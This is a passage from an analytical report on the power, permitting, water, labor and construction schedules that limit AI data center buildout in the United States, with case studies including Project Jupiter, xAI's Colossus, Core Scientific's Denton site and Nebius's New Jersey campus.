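value of lost compute = number of chips × idle hours × rental price per chip-hour

The study uses a rental price of $2.40 per chip per hour. At about 730 hours a month, 100,000 chips would earn about $175 million a month, or $2.1 billion a year.

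The table gives the results for the cheaper solar design. The study assumes a new gas plant takes four years and also tests a faster case of three years.

| Supply | Time to power | Lowest-cost share of locations, gas in 4 years | Lowest-cost share, gas in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries | 2 years | 85% | 56% |
| Grid | 2.5–5 years | 15% | 9% |
| Private gas plant | 4 or 3 years | Almost none | 35% |

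Texas is a useful example because its grid power is cheap. In the Permian Basin, solar with batteries would cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the study's grid price for Houston is 5.5 cents. The data center would draw about 100 MW on average, so solar with batteries would cost roughly $16 million more a month. One month of earlier operation would pay for about 11 months of the more expensive electricity.

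But the developer gains those early months only once and pays for the solar system over decades. At the study's 7% discount rate, the extra cost is about $2 billion in present value. Solar would have to start about 13 months before the grid connection to make up for it. In Texas, solar takes two years and the grid takes three, so solar comes close to breaking even. This fits the study's finding that the grid stays competitive in parts of the state. In a region with a five-year wait for the grid, solar would clearly be the better choice.

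The comparison depends heavily on the $2.40 hourly price, which is probably too high for some developers. Customers pay this price to rent a chip, so it has to cover the cost of buying the chip. A developer that expects its power to arrive late can buy its chips later, so it loses the rental income minus the costs it has put off. At $1 an hour, the Permian solar system would have to start more than two and a half years before the grid to pay for itself. Across the country, the median break-even price between solar and the grid is $1.61 an hour.

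The study may also undervalue speed, since a company racing to release a frontier model could value its chips at well above the rental price. The study also leaves out the cost of the grid upgrades that a large load can trigger, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is. It gives good reason to believe that developers will pay a lot for early power. Its ranking of the technologies is less certain, because that depends on the chip price, a grid wait time taken from power plants, and a two-year schedule for a kind of solar system that no one has yet proved at this scale.

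### Generating power on site

Gas turbines are the most familiar way around a slow grid connection. They run day and night and take up much less land than solar panels. But manufacturers quote waits of four to seven years for the large, efficient models, depending on the model. The study assumes delivery takes three years, based on the fastest time a manufacturer has reported, which looks optimistic for anyone ordering now.

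xAI's 122-day installation was possible despite those waits because xAI didn't have to join the back of the queue for a large power plant. Developers can use rented or smaller turbines, or ones they reserved years ago. But the supply of these is limited, so a method that worked for one of the first gigawatt-scale campuses may not work for the twentieth. When a company announces on-site gas power, it therefore matters whether it already has the turbines.

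Small turbines are expensive to run. At the study's site in eastern Colorado, plants of 10–20 MW produce power for 25–30 cents per kilowatt-hour, while large plants produce it at closer to grid prices. A private plant also needs air permits, a gas pipeline, and enough spare capacity to keep the chips running when a turbine is down for maintenance.

Gas engines work like very large truck engines. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Both come in fairly small units, so a developer can switch on part of a site while waiting for the rest, and neither depends on the supply of large turbines. The drawback is that a large site needs many units. A 1 GW campus would need a hundred 10 MW engines, not counting spares. Newkirk and colleagues leave both out of their comparison but suggest that fuel cells could cover the last few hours that solar and batteries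 can't.

Solar with batteries avoids the queues for turbines and grid connections. The study's preferred design keeps the electricity as direct current (DC), which solar panels produce and chips use. A conventional system converts it to the alternating current (AC) of the public grid and back. Skipping those conversions cuts the cost by an average of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 18%. But some of the safety equipment for large DC systems is not yet on the market, and most electrical workers have trained on AC.

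Weather and land limit where this works. A private solar system has to get through the longest run of cloudy days, so average sunshine matters less than one might expect. In the study, power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at a dry site in Colorado and 61 cents at a foggy site in northern California, though both get about the same sunlight over a year. Even the 131 MW data center would need hundreds to thousands of acres of panels, and a 1 GW campus would need nearly eight times as much.

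A developer can also take over the output of an existing power plant or reopen a retired one. This may let it avoid the wait for new turbines and use existing power lines. But few plants are suitable, and an operating plant already serves other customers. If a data center takes its output, PJM or another grid operator has to replace that power at peak hours. In December 2025, FERC found that PJM's rules for data centers beside power plants were unclear and unfair, and ordered PJM to offer new services. One lets a data center draw interruptible power from the grid until the upgrades for full service are ready.

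### Agreeing to cut demand

Grid operators plan for the few hours when demand is highest, so a data center that can stop drawing from the grid during those hours may be able to connect before the upgrades are finished. SPP's new service works this way. ERCOT's new framework has a similar option that lets ERCOT automatically reduce a site's power when nearby lines are full. Under a second ERCOT option, sites with their own generators can count that generation against the transmission capacity they need.

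This is often worthwhile for training. Shutting down all 100,000 chips in the study for 100 hours a year would cost $24 million at the rental price, compared with $2.1 billion for waiting a year. A developer can save a copy of a training run and resume it later, or keep it going with batteries and generators. Chatbot conversations are harder to pause, though a company with several sites can send some requests elsewhere.

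The developer's main risk is that it can't know how many hours of power it will lose. A site that loses 100 hours in a mild year might lose several hundred in a year with a heat wave, or after other flexible loads have connected to the same lines. Because of SPP's seven-year limit, a developer there must also secure permanent power eventually. A site with an interruptible connection still needs its transformers and its line before it can draw any power, so agreeing to cut demand helps with shortages of generation and transmission but not with a late substation.

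## Clearing permits, water and local opposition

A developer that generates its own power can skip much of the wait for the grid, but it needs approvals that a grid-connected site might not. A private gas plant needs a far bigger air permit than backup generators do, and often a new pipeline. Opponents can object to the permit and the pipeline separately.

### Who has to approve a site

The United States has no single permit for a data center. The table lists the main approvals for a gigawatt-scale campus. The times are rough estimates and vary a lot between states.

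| Approval | Who grants it | With little opposition | When contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning or land use | City or county | A few months | A year or more, with lawsuits |
| Air permit | State or local air agency | Three months to a year | One to two years |
| Water supply | Water utility or state water agency | Weeks to months | A year or more |
| Gas pipeline | FERC, or a state agency for some local lines | Two to three months by the fast route | One to two years |
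| Power line | Usually the state utility commission | About a year | Several years |
| Crossing public land | Federal or state land agency | Weeks to months | Years, or a refusal |

A developer can apply for most of these approvals at once, so the slowest one determines the wait. Even a pipeline with federal backing can take most of a year to permit. The $1.7 billion Mississippi Crossing gas pipeline joined FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal agencies' reviews, in November 2025. It finished federal permitting in September 2026, three months early, according to the Permitting Council's *Mississippi Crossing Project Completes Federal Permitting* (2026). Power lines can take much longer. SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to get its approvals.

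### Two gas plants just under the limit

Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County in southern New Mexico, has run into almost every kind of delay in the table. STACK Infrastructure, a data center developer, is building it for the cloud company Oracle, which would use it to supply computing to OpenAI. On October 14, 2025, the county's board voted 4–1 for an ordinance that reduced building permit fees for four data centers and a private power plant. Opponents soon filed a *Motion for Stay* (2025) asking a court to suspend the ordinance.

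The air permit was harder to get. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a new plant of this kind generally counts as a major source if it could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. A major source has to install the best available pollution controls and go through a longer review, which can take up to a year after the application is complete. A plant that would emit less needs only a simpler state permit.

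The developers split their power supply into two gas plants, East and West, and applied for a separate permit for each. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), reports from state files that they requested nitrogen oxide limits of 248.90 tons a year for East and 249.97 for West. Each limit is just below the 250-ton threshold, and together they are almost exactly twice it. The New Mexico Environment Department calculated that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and objected that limits so close to 250 would be hard to enforce.

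The New Mexico Environment Department accepted Project Jupiter's air permit applications as complete on January 22, 2026, and had 90 days, until April 22, to decide. By March it had received about 7,155 public comments. It ordered a public hearing and moved its decision to July 21 (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*), which doubled the review to 180 days.

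On April 27, ahead of the July deadline, the developers withdrew both applications and switched from turbines to fuel cells, with up to 2.45 GW of installed capacity according to Oracle (2026). Fuel cells would cut nitrogen oxide emissions to about 37 tons a year. The switch probably made the permit easier to get, but it required a new application, which pushed the deadline back four months to November 23.

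The second review also drew the usual objections, and some residents told the state that someone had put their names on supportive comments without their consent, States Newsroom reports. The hearing officer had planned an October hearing but moved it to September 14 at the developers' request, so that state staff would have time to decide by the deadline. New Energy Economy, a clean energy group, told the New Mexico Supreme Court that this left opponents too little time to prepare. It also argued that the hearing was premature because the project's gas pipeline had no approval yet (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*).

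An attempt to save a few weeks helped opponents win a 25-day pause in the permit process for Project Jupiter. The New Mexico Supreme Court suspended the process on August 23 and unanimously let it resume on September 17 (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

In October, Environment Department emails revealed that new modeling had doubled some estimates of pollutant concentrations, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). Oracle then promised to cut the plant's emissions by more than 30%. Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) suggests that the decision could slip past November. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) reports that on October 30, neither the department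 nor the hearing officer would rule on whether the schedule was achievable.

### An 18-mile pipeline

Fuel cells solved much of the air pollution problem, but they still need gas. Transwestern, an Energy Transfer pipeline company, plans to deliver it through a new 17.8-mile line. The line costs about $60 million, less than 1/600 of the cost of building a gigawatt of IT power.

The pipeline could deliver 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, equivalent to about 4.9 GW. If the fuel cells convert half of that energy into electricity, they can produce about 2.4 GW, which almost matches their planned capacity. Running at full power, the campus would need nearly all the gas the pipeline can deliver, and the current plan includes no grid connection as backup.

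Transwestern first tried FERC's fast route for small projects, which lets a company with a "blanket certificate" build after giving notice if no protest remains unresolved. Transwestern applied on January 29, 2026, and hoped to start construction on April 15 and finish in August. But FERC's staff protested on April 13 because the application lacked a finding from New Mexico's historic preservation office that the line would not affect historic sites.

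That office received a request to review the project on April 14, the day after the protest, according to KANW's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026). The office had 30 days to respond, and Transwestern had until May 13 to resolve the protest over the missing document. The company missed the deadline, so FERC moved the project from the faster route to a full review under section 7 of the Natural Gas Act.

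The route was also in dispute. New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused in March to let the pipeline cross state trust land. She refused again in July, citing environmental concerns and the small revenue (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). Transwestern told FERC that it had no viable alternative route.

The federal Bureau of Land Management, by contrast, approved about 16 miles of the route after a 14-day environmental review, according to P&GJ's *BLM Approves Green Chile Gas Pipeline for New Mexico Data Center*. Less than two miles of private and state land remained.

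The commissioner's refusal may delay the pipeline without stopping it. A company with a section 7 certificate can use eminent domain, the power to take land in return for compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in 2021 that this power covers state-owned land. Garcia Richard's term also expires at the end of the year, and a new commissioner could decide differently.

FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) set September 4 for FERC's own assessment and December 3 for other agencies' federal approvals. On October 5, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objected that FERC had ignored the data center's emissions. He argued that the campus can't run without the pipeline and that the pipeline would serve no other purpose (Bowling, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*, 2026).

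Torrez wants FERC to prepare a full environmental impact statement, for which federal law allows up to two years instead of one. The argument is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a 2025 US Supreme Court ruling that an agency approving one project does not have to study the effects of separate projects connected to it.

### First half of 2027, or 2029

The developers originally said publicly that the campus would be operating in the fourth quarter of 2026. On its June 2026 earnings call, Oracle told investors it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated that the campus would have no power until 2029, mainly because of the pipeline.

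Events since June make Oracle's date look hard to meet. In August, Energy Transfer moved the pipeline's opening from that month to February 2027, while Oracle maintained that the project was on schedule, according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026). Energy Transfer's original schedule allowed four months for construction. If FERC approved the line right after the December 3 deadline and construction took four months, gas would arrive in early April.

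The developers would then have less than three months to put the site into service. They could install fuel cells while the pipeline was being built, but only with an air permit. Gentin (2026) reports in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that work on the power plant hadn't started by mid-October, although crews were already working on the cooling equipment. Oracle might open the first part of the campus by the end of June 2027, but only if almost nothing else goes wrong.

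The 2029 estimate now looks too pessimistic. SemiAnalysis published it before FERC scheduled the shorter type of environmental review and the state supreme court rejected the challenge to the air permit process. If both approvals arrive around the end of 2026 or early 2027, first power in late 2027 or 2028 seems more likely than either date. If the state refuses the air permit, or a court requires a full impact statement for the pipeline, 2029 becomes plausible again.

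The difference matters because the site is so large. With typical overhead, 2.45 GW could supply about 1.75–2 GW of IT power, enough to run at least two million H100-equivalents with current chips. No single site has that much today. The real figure will be lower if some of the fuel cells are spares.

Developers who change a project's power source to get past one approval may still be held up by another. Here, the turbines failed to get through air permitting, but their replacement needed the same gas, and the pipeline depended on a state office that nobody had asked in time. In October, the federal regulator FERC proposed a simpler route for some gas projects (Howland, 2026, *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*). New Mexico would still decide on the air permit.

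### Cooling with water or with electricity

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the cheapest way to remove it is often to evaporate water. Warm water from the building runs through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away, so the site has to replace that water continuously.

Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing a kilowatt-hour takes about 1.5 liters. A data center that drew 1 GW of IT power all day and evaporated water to remove all of its heat would lose:

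24 million kilowatt-hours × 1.5 liters ≈ 36 million liters a day

That is about 9.5 million gallons, roughly what 95,000 people use at 100 gallons each. Cooling towers also drain some water to stop minerals from building up, so the site would need somewhat more. Real sites often need less, because chips don't always run at full power and many systems evaporate little or nothing in cool weather.

A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes. A data center can avoid evaporation altogether by using fans to blow outside air across radiators, as in a car, with chillers (large refrigeration units) helping on hot days. But it can also have a closed loop next to its chips and still send the heat to an evaporative tower outside, so the term "closed-loop cooling" is little guide to water use unless the developer also explains how the heat leaves the building.

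Dry cooling uses very little water but more electricity. How much more depends on the climate and on how warm the chips can run. If it raised total site power from 1.2 to 1.3 times IT power, a site with a fixed power supply would have about 8% less power for its computers. That is a much smaller loss than waiting another year for a water permit.

This is why water shortages usually change a data center's design or location. A developer can switch to dry cooling, use treated wastewater, buy water rights from farmers or build somewhere wetter. National supply is not close to being a limit, though a small town with one aquifer can still have good reason to object. If every site in Epoch AI's database ran at full power and used only evaporative cooling, the sites would need about 150 million gallons of water a day for their 15.7 GW of IT power. American farms withdrew about 118 billion gallons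 a day for irrigation in 2015, nearly 800 times as much.

Disputes over water have delayed some large data center projects. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a plan to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data center, after heavy opposition over its water use. The developer switched to air cooling and kept pursuing the same site without annexation. In Chile, Google started over on a data center near Santiago in 2024, after an environmental court partly reversed its permit because of concerns about water, and said it would use air cooling instead.

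At Project Jupiter, the water dispute was about water for construction. The state authorized an emergency well in October 2025. The state supreme court suspended use of the well's water on the same night it suspended the air permit process, though Willis notes that the order did not stop all construction. In September, the court also rejected the water challenge, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). Oracle says in *We've overhauled Project Jupiter's power plan* (2026) that the fuel cells use almost no water, but this claim covers the power plant's needs, not the water for construction.

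### Bans, moratoria and the 2026 elections

A moratorium is a temporary freeze on new permits, usually to give a government time to write rules. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills for data center moratoria. Maine came closest to a statewide moratorium, but its governor vetoed the bill, LD 307, that month. The veto had little effect on AI capacity because Maine had less than 5 MW of data centers planned. Four Indiana counties had enacted their own moratoria, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found that none of them had any data centers.

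Developers can sue, but a temporary moratorium is fairly hard to overturn. The US Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Developers have a better chance if the local government exceeded its powers under state law or skipped a required step. Many states protect projects that already have their permits or have done substantial construction, so a new moratorium usually affects the projects that have made the least progress.

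Lawsuits over individual refusals can work much faster. In 2025, Saline Township in Michigan refused to rezone farmland for a campus that became part of OpenAI's Stargate program. The developer sued, and within weeks the township settled and let the project proceed. A small local government may not be able to afford a long case against a company with billions of dollars at stake.

Orennia, an energy analytics firm, estimates that 191 GW of planned data center capacity faces new risk after the November 2026 midterms, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is nearly twice what Epoch AI and EPRI projected for AI worldwide in 2030, so developers could not have built most of it by then whatever the election result. The estimate covers all capacity exposed to political risk, and only some of it will meet a ban or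 a refusal.

### Does opposition reach the sites that matter?

SemiAnalysis argues that opposition mostly stops projects that were never close to construction. When a county rejects a rezoning, the developer often hasn't ordered equipment or signed a grid agreement, so the rejection removes no computing power that anyone expected soon. Over the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast by only about 1% for data centers that the largest North American cloud companies build for themselves, despite frequent news of cancellations. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast and so has an interest in defending it, but its explanation fits the moratoria in Maine and Indiana well.

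The explanation fits less well in places where companies want to build. The developer Compass withdrew from a project in Prince William County, in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. SemiAnalysis counts this among the early-stage losses, along with rejected rezonings in Georgia. The Compass project had no capacity due in 2026, but its loss removes a site that someone might have used in 2029.

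Opposition has also reached projects with customers and money, such as Project Jupiter. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) finds that local opposition, together with shortages of workers and equipment, threatens even prominent projects backed by large technology companies. The biggest political intervention so far came in Texas, where the governor's August pause affected the whole ERCOT queue. Texas counties have little power over zoning, so a shift in state politicians' views could matter more there than dozens of county votes.

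Permits, water and local opposition will probably have little effect on compute in 2027, because most sites due to open that year already have their main permits and are under construction. A wave of restrictions in Texas, Ohio and Georgia in 2027 would mostly affect sites planned for 2029 and later. Developers would move some of those projects elsewhere, but they would need new land, permits and grid connections, and many of the easiest sites would already be taken.

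## Scheduling construction and finding the step that decides the date

By the time a developer has its permits and can start building, it may have been working on the site for years. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that going from buying land to delivering a data center can take more than four years. Published build times are much shorter because they usually start when crews break ground.

### From bare ground to working chips

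The durations in the table are rough estimates for one 100–200 MW building. A hall is a large room that holds computers.

| Stage | Work | Duration | What can overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground works | Crews level the land, pour foundations and bury pipes and cables | 2–4 months | Factories make the electrical equipment |
| Shell | Crews put up the frame, walls and roof | 3–6 months | Work can start at one end while foundations go in at the other |
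| Electrical and cooling installation | Electricians and pipefitters install transformers, switchgear, batteries, chillers and pipes | 6–10 months | Outdoor equipment can go in before the roof is finished |
| Testing | Engineers run every system at full load | 2–4 months | Engineers can test one hall while crews fit out the next |
| Chips and network | Technicians install racks, connect fiber and run test jobs | 1–3 months | Finished halls can start work early |

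One after another, these stages would take 14–27 months. With overlap, 12–18 months is realistic.

The shell is the easiest stage of construction to see from outside, but it is a poor guide to how close a building is to opening because most of the work comes after it. Electrical subcontractors receive 45–70% of a data center's construction budget, according to an electricians' union cited by Insurance Journal (2026).

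Testing is hard to speed up, because a hall needs power and cooling before engineers can test it. They check each machine separately, then the connected systems, then the whole hall. The chips usually haven't arrived yet, so the engineers bring in load banks, which are large electric heaters that draw about as much power as the chips will. They also cut the main supply to check that the batteries and generators take over. If a transformer fails at this point, a replacement can take longer to arrive than the building's shell took to build.

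Installing chips can be quick. At a site in Denton, Texas, the cloud company CoreWeave went from a few racks in November 2025 to more than 16,000 chips by the end of December, and brought over 2,000 of them online in a single day, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). xAI took 19 days to go from its first rack to training, according to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor's blog post.

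Developers have to order electrical equipment well before construction begins, because most critical items take over a year to arrive. Manufacturers quote three to five years for the tap-changer bushing, a part that large transformers can't ship without. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the biggest cloud companies now order transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site, and that buyers pay in advance to hold a place in the queue. A smaller developer that waits for financing before ordering may break ground on the same day as a large one but open much later.

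### The critical path

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, and it determines the earliest date a site can open. Any other step has some float, which is the time it can slip without changing that date.

Suppose a building takes 18 months, on-site power takes 20 and a grid connection takes 36, and all the work starts on the same day. The site can open once it has a finished building and one source of power, so the later of these two determines the opening date.

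| What happens | Opens with on-site power | Opens with grid power |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | Month 20 | Month 36 |
| The building slips four months | Month 22 | Month 36 |
| The power slips four months | Month 24 | Month 40 |
| Both slip four months | Month 24 | Month 40 |
| The building finishes six months early | Month 20 | Month 36 |

With on-site power, the building has two months of float, so a four-month slip in its construction delays the site by two months. The same slip causes no delay with grid power, because the building then has 18 months of float. If the building and the power both slip by four months, the site is delayed by four months, not eight, so adding up every reported delay will overstate how late a project is.

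Switching from the grid to on-site power saves this developer 16 months but uses up nearly all of the building's float. Construction problems that would not have affected the opening date during a three-year wait for the grid can now delay it. Slow construction should therefore matter more as more developers generate their own power.

Real schedules are less certain than this. If a site needs ten things to open, and each independently has a 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The odds are somewhat better if the items share risks, such as a storm that delays several of them at once. A schedule can therefore be too optimistic even when every estimate in it is reasonable.

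Outsiders can also mistake an effect of a delay for its cause. A developer that learns its power will be a year late has little reason to pay for a building that would stand empty, so it may slow the work. Satellite images would then show slow construction, even though the late power caused the delay.

### How long large sites take

Epoch AI records when crews visibly start clearing land or building at each large site, when the site first shows signs of operating, and when its total power reaches 1 GW. In November 2025, it estimated that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the first visible work to 1 GW, which it summarized as build times that "can be 2 years or less" (Epoch AI, 2025).

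Stargate Abilene is a fairly typical case. The developer, Crusoe, started construction in June 2024, and Epoch AI judged that the first two buildings were probably fully operational by late September 2025, about 15 months later. By late November 2026, the campus had 824 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI, or about 1.15 GW in total with typical overhead. The campus therefore took at most 29 months to reach 1 GW of total power.

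The date of first operation is partly an assumption. Epoch AI normally sets it 150 days after the roof is finished, to allow for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of both. The data can therefore show a long delay in installation, but not whether a normal building takes 100 or 200 days to go from finished roof to first operation.

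The 1 GW date depends on how well Epoch AI can estimate power from cooling units. A unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how fast its fans run, but the estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference figures Epoch AI could find. At a site that adds 100 MW a month, an error of 200 MW would move the 1 GW date by two months. Satellite images also don't show chips, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that water-cooled chillers are generally indoors.

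A bigger problem is that some of the dates were forecasts. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW between January and July 2026, but by late November only three clearly had. The other two, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, had 676 MW and 636 MW of IT power, so each was below 1 GW even with generous overhead. Late construction may not explain the whole gap, because Epoch AI had called the Microsoft site borderline and may have revised its power estimates since.

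SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers many more sites. SynMax, a satellite data company, followed 138 US projects due to open in 2025, totaling 9 GW. The median build time was five months shorter than planners had assumed in their models, though those assumptions may have been too cautious. The median excludes both extreme delays and unusually fast builds. SynMax also found that large projects no longer take longer than small ones.

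In one of those fast builds, Meta started clearing land on April 27, 2025, had the first structures up by June 22, and put chips in weatherproof tents while the permanent buildings were unfinished. Overall, Meta's 11 projects still took longer than the industry average.

### Why the first Colossus took 122 days

xAI says outsiders told it to expect the first Colossus to take 24 months, according to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It finished in 122 days. By September 2, 2024, the site had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and Epoch AI dates the doubling to 200,000 to February 2025.

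xAI saved the most time by using an existing building, a former Electrolux factory in Memphis with 750,000 square feet of floor space. This removed the ground works and most of the shell from the schedule, saving five to ten months on the estimates above.

xAI still had to fit out the factory far faster than usual, and temporary equipment helped, including its gas turbines. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said it had leased about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. If that is right, no more than a few companies could have done the same at the same time.

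The first Colossus began at around 140 MW, so its 122 days should be compared with the time other sites take to reach first operation. Abilene took about 15 months, nearly four times as long. Developers can repeat part of what xAI did wherever they can find a large empty building and rent power equipment, but a campus of several gigawatts needs new buildings and permanent equipment.

### Denton: half a year late

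Construction can be slow even when a company reuses old buildings. Core Scientific, a bitcoin mining company, already had buildings and power in Denton when it began converting the site for CoreWeave, which planned to lease the capacity to OpenAI. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists a cost of $635 million, a start date of November 1, 2024, and a completion date of December 29, 2025, almost 14 months later.

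Core Scientific had promised to begin delivering capacity to CoreWeave by the end of June 2025. In May it announced the first 8 MW at Denton and said it was on track to deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of the year, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The 250 MW may have included other sites. The first 8 MW met the June deadline but made up about 3% of the 260 MW planned for the Denton campus.

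When Core Scientific announced its results for the fourth quarter of 2024, it had already reported permitting difficulties and a redesign for Nvidia's new GB200 chips, and it planned to expand the site by 70 MW. Then heavy rain and wind stopped contractors from pouring concrete for about 60 days over the summer, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also caused some of the delay. Their satellite image from October 29, two months before the deadline, shows several buildings with no chillers.

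Fortune (2025) reports that on November 10, CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion and blamed an outside developer that was behind schedule. CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract because the affected customer accepted later delivery of its computing power and a later end date.

CoreWeave had installed 16,000 chips by the end of December. If they were GB200s, at roughly 2 kW each including other equipment, they would draw about 32 MW, or about an eighth of the completed campus's IT power. All seven buildings were running by mid-2026, with 262 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*.

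Denton was about six months late. The weather could have caused at most two months of that delay, even if the concrete was on the critical path for all 60 days. The redesign, permits and equipment problems probably caused most of the rest, but the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Nebius: fast, and still late

The cloud company Nebius has a 300 MW campus in New Jersey, built by DataOne, a developer with no track record in US data centers. In March 2025, DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW phase in four months, using precast concrete and factory-assembled sections. It also published a schedule for each step, which Knuhtsen and colleagues compare with satellite images and later statements.

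| Capacity | Target in March 2025 | Estimated delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | Around October 2025 |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 |
| 100 MW | End of 2025 | After February 2026 |

Late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months. After that, the shell went up very quickly, but the electrical and cooling work took far longer. In September 2025 a DataOne executive said the 50 MW building was about to be delivered, while crews were lifting chillers for only the first 25 MW onto the roof. Crews were still installing the second set on December 15.

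The full 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, six or seven months longer than the four-month plan but only four or five months later than the published September date. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider that very fast by industry standards. A compute forecast based on DataOne's promises would have been months too early, while one based on ordinary construction times would have been too late.

At both Denton and Nebius, missing chillers revealed the delay before the companies admitted its full length. A site with a finished roof but no cooling equipment around it is probably at least a few months from running chips.

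### Electricians are in short supply

The largest data center projects need up to 4,000 construction workers at their peak, according to Quartz (2026), and electricians are especially scarce. In Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), Abilene master electrician Scotty Wristen said that one local company lost 42 workers in one day and that data centers pay at least triple what he can offer. A local homebuilder told Insurance Journal that data centers pay double and that his houses now take two months longer to finish.

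It makes sense that houses are delayed first, because data center companies can easily outbid homebuilders for workers. Paying 4,000 workers an extra $10,000 a month each would cost $40 million a month, while 100,000 H100 chips, a small fraction of a gigawatt campus, rent for about $175 million a month. The higher wages are worth paying even if they save only a little time.

Raising pay works less well when data centers mostly compete with each other for electricians, because it then moves them between sites without adding any. Training a new electrician through an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. The Texas Tribune reports that in November 2025, Texas stopped making electricians licensed in Alabama, Arkansas or Iowa requalify from scratch, but that helps Texas partly at the expense of those states.

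The largest worker shortage figures in the news are poor evidence of delays in power and data center construction. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimates that American construction needs 349,000 more workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. Those figures cover the whole construction industry, and most of the 2026 demand comes from retirements.

There is little direct evidence that labor shortages delay data centers, and so far the shortage is easier to see in costs than in opening dates. A report by the staffing firm Broadstaff found that shortages were already affecting construction schedules and testing, according to Fortune (2026), though staffing firms benefit from that message. Gadget Review's *Texas Data Centers Are Stealing Electricians From Homebuilders* reports that Oracle moved some completion dates from 2027 to 2028 partly because of labor, which Oracle disputes.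 Voltgrid News notes that CNBC's reporting from Abilene doesn't tie any project to a delay of a specific length. It also cites a survey by the consultancy Turner & Townsend in which data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026.

Developers can use fewer electricians on site by having factories assemble and wire whole sections of a building. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that companies which paid inflated wages and housed workers in Abilene are increasingly doing this at their next sites. The Nebius project suggests that factory assembly speeds up the shell more than the final connections, which crews still have to make and test on site.

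### Redesigning for new chips

Nvidia releases about one or two new generations of chips in the time it takes to build a data center, so a developer may have to change the design during construction. An air-cooled rack of H100s typically draws about 40 kW. A GB200 rack draws around 120 kW, so it needs much larger power connections, as well as liquid cooling with pumps, heat exchangers and pipes to every rack. These changes are fairly cheap to make during design but expensive once the floor is in.

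Denton is the best-documented case of a redesign that contributed to a delay. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft also paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025. Microsoft said it wanted to consider how recent changes in technology might affect the design, but it was also reviewing the project's scope, so chips may not have been the main reason for the pause.

A delay of this kind can eventually increase the total computing a site does. Suppose a redesign delays a site by six months but lets it use chips that do 40% more work per watt. The site loses half a year of computing and then gains 40% a year over the old design, so its total catches up 15 months after it opens. The delay is worthwhile for a building that will run for decades, but not for a developer that needs the compute for its next model.

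## Comparing promised dates with what was built

Denton and the Nebius campus both opened months late, but analysts wrote about them because they had trouble, so they can't show how late data centers usually are. Measuring the usual delay requires a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. In 2026, three research firms published results based on such lists, with headline figures ranging from about 1% to about half.

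### How to measure slippage

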